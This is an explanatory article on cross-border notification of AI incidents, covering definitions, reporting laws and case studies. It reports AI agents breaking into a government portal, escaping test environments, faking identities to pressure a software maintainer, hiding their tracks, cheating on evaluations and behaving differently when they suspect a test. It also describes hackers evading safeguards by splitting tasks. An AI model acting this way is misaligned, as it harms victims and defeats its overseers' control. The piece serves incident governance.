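# Notifying other countries of AI incidents: one channel for misuse and loss of control

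## Two kinds of AI incident and the idea of a shared channel

International notification of artificial intelligence (AI) incidents is the practice of one government warning another that an AI system has caused serious harm or looks likely to. A company in one country can train a system that people use in a hundred others, but each government's authority to deal with it mostly ends at its own border. When something goes wrong, the company often sees the first signs in its own logs, while the harm may fall on a hospital or a power grid on another continent. The government there can disconnect machines, warn the public or make arrests, but it may be the last to know. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem from the side of the developer, the company or laboratory that built or trained the system. A developer may see its model help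 someone with a weapon, or discover that someone has stolen the model, but be unable to see what happens next.

Governments have only begun to arrange such warnings. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported. The effect of any such agreement depends heavily on what "AI incident" means, and specialists who study incidents disagree about what the term covers.

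### What counts as an AI incident

At its simplest, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or contributes to it. The main intergovernmental definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew it up for the OECD with the help of a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An event qualifies if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

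- injury to people or harm to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

"Use" here includes deliberate misuse, so the definition covers criminal acts as well as malfunctions. A series of small events can also count as one incident.

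The OECD calls an event an AI incident only if harm has actually happened. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. The OECD also distinguishes events by severity. A serious AI incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and an AI disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. This is the most useful category for warnings, because a warning at that stage can still change what happens.

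The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editors interpret "near" strictly. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked.

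Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also accepts events that could have caused harm, but only once they become public. They find that policy bodies such as the OECD and the EU mostly define incidents as events that have caused harm, while the independent databases tend to count potential harm too.

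None of these definitions suits a warning between governments particularly well. A government may need to warn others about an incident that no newspaper has reported. Atherton and McGregor's guide normally leaves out errors that stay inside testing. That is sensible for an archive of public harms, but a neighbouring country might want to know about a system that starts evading its operators in a laboratory.

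### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Five narrower terms do most of the work in discussions of notification.

- A **misuse event** is an incident in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Example: a fraudster clones a relative's voice and talks the victim into a bank transfer.
- An **accident** is harm from an AI system that nobody intended and that involves no pursuit of a goal against the operators' limits. Example: a legal drafting tool invents precedents and a law firm files them in court.
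- A **loss-of-control event** occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, and they do not notice or cannot promptly stop it. Example: a software agent copies itself to a rented server and its engineers find out a week later.
- A **near miss** is an event that almost caused serious harm. Example: the worker reaches the robot's power switch in time.
- A **precursor** is behaviour or a condition that tends to come before serious harm. Example: someone steals a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can run.

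A near miss is nearly over by the time anyone records it, while a precursor may persist quietly for months. Gomez and colleagues treat a few precursors as urgent enough to call for an international response even if nobody has yet been harmed. These are stolen model weights, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a developer's loss of control over its model.

Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define, because people use it for events of very different sizes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes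 humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include cases where they later regain control.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control in AI research or in other safety-critical industries, and instead proposed three degrees of it in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes, such as human extinction.

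A mild case from December 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an incident counts as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was given a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt the production environment, the live system that customers depend on, and the service went down for 13 hours. The paper uses the case to show how control can slip after deployment, but it also says the system was working as designed. Whether this was a loss-of-control event depends on the agent's permissions. If its operators had prohibited deletion and the agent got round the restriction, the label fits. If its permissions allowed deletion, the outage was an accident.

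The wide definition is better for a notification channel, because a government that may send a warning only once control is close to unrecoverable will send it too late. The narrow definition serves planners who are preparing for catastrophe, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts it to keep lesser events out. A wide definition will bring in more reports of minor events, so it needs a good filter. Stix and colleagues worry that a vague term will lead people to raise false alarms over trivial events and miss the early signs of serious ones.

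The existing collections are little help with that filter. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) sorts events into attacks on AI systems, misuse and unintentional harms, with no separate class for loss of control. Loss-of-control events would presumably be grouped with the unintentional harms, alongside the invented precedents. This is a poor fit because a faulty drafting tool doesn't resist being switched off, as a system in a loss-of-control event might.

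### Easy and hard alignment

How often governments should expect loss-of-control events depends on how well AI systems are aligned, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend, and nobody can yet measure that. Alignment takes work because developers train a modern system on enormous amounts of text, then reward it for answers that people or other AI systems judge to be good, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They find out what it has learned largely by watching what it does.

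Alignment difficulty is how hard this is for capable systems, and it runs along a scale. At the easy end, ordinary training of this kind works if developers do it carefully, and the remaining faults resemble software bugs that testers can find and patch. At the hard end, capable systems learn to behave well while someone is checking and to pursue something else when nobody is, so good test results are no longer good evidence of how they behave unobserved.

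Researchers disagree about which point on the scale is right, and some have changed their views substantially. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* opens with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because current methods looked sufficient. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, had cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

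Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who both work on alignment at Anthropic, were more guarded than the optimists, whose evidence came mostly from systems that humans could still check. Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but told Transformer that the crucial test, overseeing systems smarter than humans, was still to come. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* explained that this test is different because today's methods rely on people reading and understanding what a model produces, which at some point they will not be able to do.

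If alignment turns out to be easy, governments will mostly need to notify each other of misuse and accidents. A thief could still steal a well-aligned model's weights and retrain it. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions unrelated to misalignment could occur even if someone solved the alignment problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that even perfectly designed safety rules will not prevent every serious harm, so authorities need a way to learn about the harms that occur.

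If alignment is hard, governments still have to warn each other about misuse and accidents, and also about systems that act on their own against their operators' wishes.

The claim to test is that a notification channel is worth having in both cases. If incidents are easy to manage, the channel might add little because police forces and cybersecurity agencies already pass on most of the important information. If they are hard to manage, a warning might reach a government that can no longer act on it.

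### From the first sign to a foreign response

Any such warning has to go through six steps. Suppose someone uses a model from a developer in one country to look for ways to break into another country's water utilities.

1. Someone notices a sign. A monitoring tool at the developer flags an account that keeps asking about one brand of pump controller.
2. The developer tells its own government, because a law requires it or because a manager decides to.
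3. Officials test the event against a threshold, the test that decides whether they must report it.
4. They write a message that sets out what happened, which model was involved and how sure they are.
5. The message reaches the other government through its contact point, the named office, open at all hours, that sends and receives alerts for a country.
6. The receiving government acts. It might warn the utilities, take the controllers offline or come back with questions.

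The notification channel is this whole arrangement between the notifying and receiving governments, made up of the threshold, message, contact points and follow-up. A direct line, the staffed communication link between two governments, is only one part of it and is useless if the event never gets past the second step.

The same six steps apply if an AI agent that has escaped the limits its operators set is probing the pumps. In that case, however, there is no customer account to close, and the developer has to report its own failure rather than someone else's crime.

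Problems early in the sequence affect the later steps. Gomez and colleagues applied their own escalation criteria to ten incidents and variants of them. By these criteria, five needed international coordination, two warranted an alert or support, and three needed no international response. Where the criteria worked poorly, the cause was often that nobody held the necessary data or had defined the harm. Ten hand-picked cases cannot show how often this happens, but officials cannot apply a threshold to facts they never received.

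### National laws, shared data and urgent alerts

Three arrangements go by the name of "incident reporting", and it is easy to take one as a substitute for another.

National reporting laws require companies to tell an authority at home, within deadlines that Sidhu and colleagues set out. Under the EU AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has since adopted California's definition of a reportable event. These laws can supply the second step of the sequence, but a company can meet all these deadlines without anyone telling the country where the harm is happening.

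Routinely sharing incident data helps countries learn from each other over months and years. The leading example is the OECD's common reporting format. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 candidate criteria for the format to 29, seven of them mandatory. The format is meant to complement national reporting systems, and the paper contains no guidance on what to do after an incident.

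The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software scans the coverage daily, picks up events from one to four days earlier, and probably catches only a subset of what happens. This is enough to spot trends, as the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) does across 14 themes, but the monitor cannot detect incidents that journalists have not reported.

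An urgent alert is a message from one government to another about a particular event, sent early enough for the recipient to act. Hours can matter, the contents may have to stay secret, and the sender will often have only partial facts. Officials may have to send the alert before they know whether a person or the AI system itself is causing the incident.

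## Three incidents of 2025 and 2026 and how the news travelled

Most AI incidents leave no public record of who warned whom, but three recent cases left enough of one to trace how the news travelled from the first sign to the people who could act on it. An OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, AI agents in a British government test targeted real people on the open internet, and hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage. The espionage was plainly misuse, while the other two are harder to classify.

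### Australia's Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has a website where anyone can download health spending statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had an AI agent research medical spending. An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps on its own. This one was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

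The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline from them. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June in Canberra. Both dates appear in the press because it was still 18 June in California.

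Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a digest of press coverage, fills in some of the later dates. In Canberra time, the news moved like this:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
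| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
| 19 September | News has reached the prime minister's office and the central cyber and AI safety bodies | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

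Press reports often give the delay before the email as 84 days. That figure uses the Californian date of the break-in and the Australian date of the email, but in a single time zone the gap was 83 days.

OpenAI discovered the break-in only in mid-August, while reviewing billions of old training and test runs. It had started the review because other OpenAI agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July.

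Another 29 days passed before OpenAI wrote to Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the company later explained that it had wanted to finish investigating before sending a full report, and conceded that it should have shared its early results. The delay was risky because the flaw let anyone who found it run instructions on a government server without an account or password. During those weeks, OpenAI had evidence of the flaw while the server's owner had none. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention it.

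OpenAI's five-paragraph email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, at an address where Services Australia takes cyber security tip-offs from the public. OpenAI offered to brief the agency's security teams and send supporting evidence. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so they should have seen the email on Thursday, but nobody noticed it until 2.12 pm on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived.

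OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff handled it as one. On the Monday they began checking whether the flaw was real, and the chief information security officer told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". But OpenAI's email also reported that an AI model had already used the flaw, which set it apart from an ordinary outside tip about a website, for which the staff's approach would be reasonable. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, the agency's public instructions for such tips, sends anyone reporting an actual cyber-attack to the Signals Directorate instead. If OpenAI had called the event an intrusion and reported it there, the national cyber agency could have had the news on the first day instead of the fifth.

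The technical staff got on with closing the hole, but word took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age. Nobody took up OpenAI's offer of a briefing until 22 September, when officials held a technical briefing with the company. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government had not been confident until then that it knew what the agent had done (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

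When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went public on 24 September, he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". It had, but his own government accounted for a tenth of the time the news took to reach his office.

By then the two sides agreed on much of what had happened. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) sets out their positions on the day. OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither side had evidence that it had reached patients' records. Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server, which OpenAI's public account did not confirm and which government investigators were still examining. In its September email to Services Australia, the text of which came out later, OpenAI had said that the model had been able to "create and read back a small test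 file on the server". It remains unclear whether the agent wrote anything more than that file.

The government ordered a rapid review, which was also supposed to look into why Australia's own security agencies had missed the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes the outcome. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it withheld the findings, so the public still has no answer on the agencies' failure. The recommendations ask officials to:

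- consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents
- explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses promptly
- consider a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm

EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that none of this creates a duty yet. Albanese promised legislation in 2027 and a regulator with the power to fine companies. The government judged OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but the company will not face criminal penalties. Albanese called the breach "minor" in terms of personal privacy. The incident also led to two taskforces, one in the government and one that OpenAI announced with its apology on 29 September. OpenAI's is meant to prevent future attacks, according to AAP's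 *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The news had a much shorter distance to travel in Britain, because a government body was the first to spot the trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026 it was testing how well agents could attack simulated computer networks, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what went wrong.

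AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It left the agents connected to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, from the American developer Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

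In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the change.

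The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The maintainer had seen signs of the attack before AISI stopped the agent, but could hardly have guessed that it came from a British government laboratory.

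AISI then told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties and investigated with Anthropic and OpenAI. The report was public by 5 August, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it on a blog (Willison, 2026), eight days after the alert and eleven after the first unsanctioned action. AISI did not state in its account whether it had warned any foreign government, although the agents had acted on a platform that programmers around the world use.

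AISI and Anthropic published deeper analyses in October. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less and more often remarked that they were in a test. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". These papers were useful to researchers and developers but came far too late to serve as a warning. AISI had given the warning in its August report, when it still had only part of the answer.

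### The Claude Code espionage campaign

Ten months earlier Anthropic had found people spying with Claude Code, its tool that lets programmers hand work to an AI agent. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, in September 2025 a group with probable links to China had Claude Code search for weaknesses, break in, collect passwords and extract data at about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent and by lying to it about who they were.

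Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) comes from its threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it, while banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It published the report in November, about two months after detection. National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* adds that Anthropic shared its findings with industry partners.

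This looks like the best-handled of the three cases, but Anthropic did not name the agencies it told, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for notification. If a target was a ministry or a chemical firm outside the United States, its government may have heard from Anthropic, the US government or the victim, or it may not have heard until the November report.

### Comparing the delays

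| Case | First observer | First outside recipient | Delay | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's security team, reviewing old runs | Services Australia, through a public inbox | 83 days from the break-in, at least 29 from OpenAI's own record | Close the portal and move the data |
| AISI test | AISI's security monitoring | GitHub and other affected parties | At most 8 days from the alert, 11 from the first action | Remove what the agents had left and notify users |
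| Claude Code espionage | Anthropic's threat intelligence team | Affected organisations and unnamed authorities | Within about 10 days of detection; 2 months for the public | Look for the intruders and lock them out |

The rows measure delay from different starting points. The Anthropic figure starts at detection, because the company's report doesn't show how long the hackers had been at work before mid-September. The Medicare figure starts at the break-in itself, which outsiders know about only because OpenAI went back through its logs. The most comparable measure is the time from the developer's own discovery to the first message to a victim, which was at least 29 days for OpenAI and ten or fewer for Anthropic.

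The kind of event probably explains part of that difference. Anthropic has a team dedicated to catching people who misuse its models, and it could ban their accounts while it told the victims. When OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, the run was long over. There was no attacker to stop, and telling Australia meant admitting to an intrusion by its own system. A two-month-old intrusion also looks less urgent than one in progress, even though the server was still vulnerable.

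The public record of the three incidents contains no alert from one government to another. OpenAI wrote directly to a foreign agency, AISI contacted a platform, and Anthropic contacted victims and authorities it did not name. Governments may have alerted each other privately, particularly about the espionage. But in the best-documented case, the first notice was an email from a company to an inbox meant for the public.

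### Other breaches since July 2026

The July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, led OpenAI to the Medicare break-in. During a security test, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped their sealed environment, reached the internet and then attacked Hugging Face. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reported at the end of July that OpenAI had found more outside services affected than it first disclosed.

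Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that the attack went on for days and that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. Newsday reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. A victim without Hugging Face's expertise would probably have taken the agent for an ordinary criminal, and so would have had no reason to contact OpenAI.

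On 4 August, a group of US state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all materials on any earlier incident in which one of its models or agents had entered a computer system without authorisation (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Within eight days, OpenAI's security team had a record of the Medicare break-in, but Australia did not learn of it for another four weeks.

More cases followed over the summer:

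- OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them, as Fortune (2026) reported in September.
- Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests by a single evaluation partner. The partner's set-up was wrong. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the real internet.
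- An Australian asked an assistant called OpenClaw, built on Claude, to book a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and exploited it, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. It also removed another customer from the waiting list and could not undo this.

The government seems to have learned of the gym case from the press. Australia's public broadcaster ran the story on 10 August, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about it the next day. Although the harm was trivial, officials learned of this case a month before they heard that an agent had been inside a government server.

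These cases are a biased sample, because most come from a few developers and testers who searched their records after something had gone wrong. Organisations that keep no such records, or have not searched them, have no such cases to disclose.

### Loss of control or accidents of testing?

In both the Medicare and AISI cases, the operators failed to notice in time what their agents were doing. OpenAI missed its agent's break-in for up to 54 days, and AISI missed its agents' behaviour for up to three days. Whether the cases count as loss-of-control events therefore depends on whether the agents went outside limits their operators had set.

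Marles's account supports calling the Medicare breach a loss of control. He said that when the portal denied the agent information, the agent turned to "misaligned behavior" to get in, without being asked to. OpenAI similarly said that its models "took actions we did not intend". A week before the news broke, it had announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases of misalignment, including models that act without authorisation.

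The opposite reading is that OpenAI ran a persistent agent without the usual safeguards and gave it a research question and access to the internet. On this view, the agent did what a poorly supervised tool can be expected to do. The portal was public, and Marles himself said the fence around the data was not "particularly high". In its email, OpenAI also reported no sign that the model had kept any access. If nobody had told the agent to stay out of restricted systems, it crossed limits set by Services Australia but, strictly, none set by OpenAI.

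That seems too generous to OpenAI. An operator does not have to tell a research assistant not to break into a government server. The Medicare breach is better classed as a loss-of-control event, though it was brief and did little harm. It would be a "deviation" on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed.

The AISI case is less clear-cut. Much of the evidence that it was an accident comes from AISI's own disclosures. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and had not told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI also stressed that no agent had broken out of the secure test environment. It was unsure whether the agent had understood that its targets were real.

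Once the agent met resistance, it invented people, covered its tracks when challenged and used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. Some agents behaved like this even in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. In the October replays, telling Mythos 5 that the target was real made no difference to how often it attacked, which weakens the idea that it attacked only because it thought its targets were fictional.

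Researchers who think alignment is fairly easy can point out that every fault AISI listed has a practical fix, such as tighter network controls, live monitoring and clearer tasks, and that newer models attacked less. Those who expect alignment to be hard can point out that the newer models also remarked more often that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they suspect they are being watched. The replays do not show how much of the improvement this explains.

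For GitHub and Services Australia, the label mattered less than knowing that an AI agent was responsible and whether it was still running. At first, only the operator knew either.

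## How a government first learns of an incident

A government was the first to notice only one of the three incidents described above, because it was running the test. Normally officials have to wait for a developer, a victim, a worried employee or a journalist to tell them. Their chances of hearing about an incident depend a good deal on whether a person or the AI system itself caused it.

### Who notices first

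Misuse tends to leave traces in several places. If an attacker uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can see the requests. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which filters check requests and answers as they pass, slower and more careful checks review whatever the filters flag, and developers periodically search stored logs for patterns that a single conversation would not reveal. If the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run, the developer sees nothing. The first to notice is the victim, or perhaps an intelligence service already watching the attacker. Intelligence services have their own reason to keep quiet, because a warning can reveal how they found out.

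Victims see the damage but often not what caused it, and Gomez and colleagues found that developers may see the cause without seeing the harm.

Monitoring software also misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents occurred in ordinary commercial services, and a system trying to avoid notice would presumably be harder to catch.

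When an AI system misbehaves inside a laboratory, there may be no victim and no police report, and only the developer has the logs. The developer also has the least reason to report the incident, since a report is in effect an admission that could bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and bad press. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", meaning that the company that sees the safety problem also decides whether anyone else hears of it.

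If alignment is easy, most serious incidents will be misuse, which developers, victims and police will each have some chance of noticing. If it is hard, some systems will hide what they are doing, and even the developer may not know. The first sign might then be an unusual log entry at a company that has never dealt with the developer.

Few governments have the means to look for incidents themselves. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI models, but only one of these, the European AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, has the power to act on what it finds. Independent evaluators told other researchers that developers grant access inconsistently, and for days rather than weeks. Most governments therefore depend on developers to report incidents, either voluntarily or because the law requires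 it.

### What developers must report

These are the main rules as of early December 2026. The EU's Code of Practice and the Korean guidelines are voluntary, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The authority of the member state where it happened, or the AI Office for some systems |
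| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | As Article 55, with a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen or escaped weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
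| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or police or another public safety body in the 24-hour case |
| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or a user's illegal activity | No fixed period | "Relevant" authorities |
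| China, cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | A cyber incident above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial internet regulator |
| South Korea, financial AI guidelines | An AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk has occurred or may occur | "Immediately" | The financial supervisor |
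| Japan, government procurement guideline | An AI incident in a public body | No fixed period | Another part of government |
| India, CERT-In guidelines | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks | 6 hours | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team |

#### The European Union

Of the two EU duties, Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, medical devices or critical infrastructure. Article 55 applies to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

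Lawyers' accounts differ on whether Article 73 applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July. The Omnibus postponed most duties on high-risk systems. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when the deal was still provisional, listed incident reporting among the delayed duties. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Schwab and colleagues count Article 73 as binding and in force.

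Both readings probably have much the same effect for now, because the test for which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part. That test starts to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 December 2027. Until then, the Article 73 duty applies, but few systems are clearly subject to it.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Incident reports about these systems go to the AI Office under the same deadlines. This should also help with warnings from abroad, because a foreign government with news about a major chatbot has one obvious office to call in Brussels instead of 27 national ones.

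For the most capable models, Article 55 matters more, but its weakness is that it sets no deadline. Schwab and colleagues check whether each reporting duty has a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. Without a deadline, there is no point at which a company is clearly in breach. The Code of Practice sets deadlines, but only for companies that sign it. Most of the big American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

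Developers can also argue about what counts as a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the Article 55 duty depends on one definition of uncertain scope. The definition lists deaths, infrastructure failures, breaches of EU rights law and serious damage, and the break-in at an Australian statistics portal does not clearly fit any of these. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian break-in. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and argues for a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

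#### California and the states that followed

California's law has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs pass. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
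- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

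Only deception can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and it doesn't count if the model was in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

California's AI safety law had its first big test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed the hack voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those did not trigger the law either.

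OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to count conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would have covered the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare portal incident. They would not cover an agent that deceives its own developer or harasses a volunteer programmer, as Mythos 5 did in the British test.

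Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required companies to report incidents within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own and the escape of its weights, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster, even if it hurt no one. Officials and companies would still have argued over whether the Hugging Face attack raised the risk enough.

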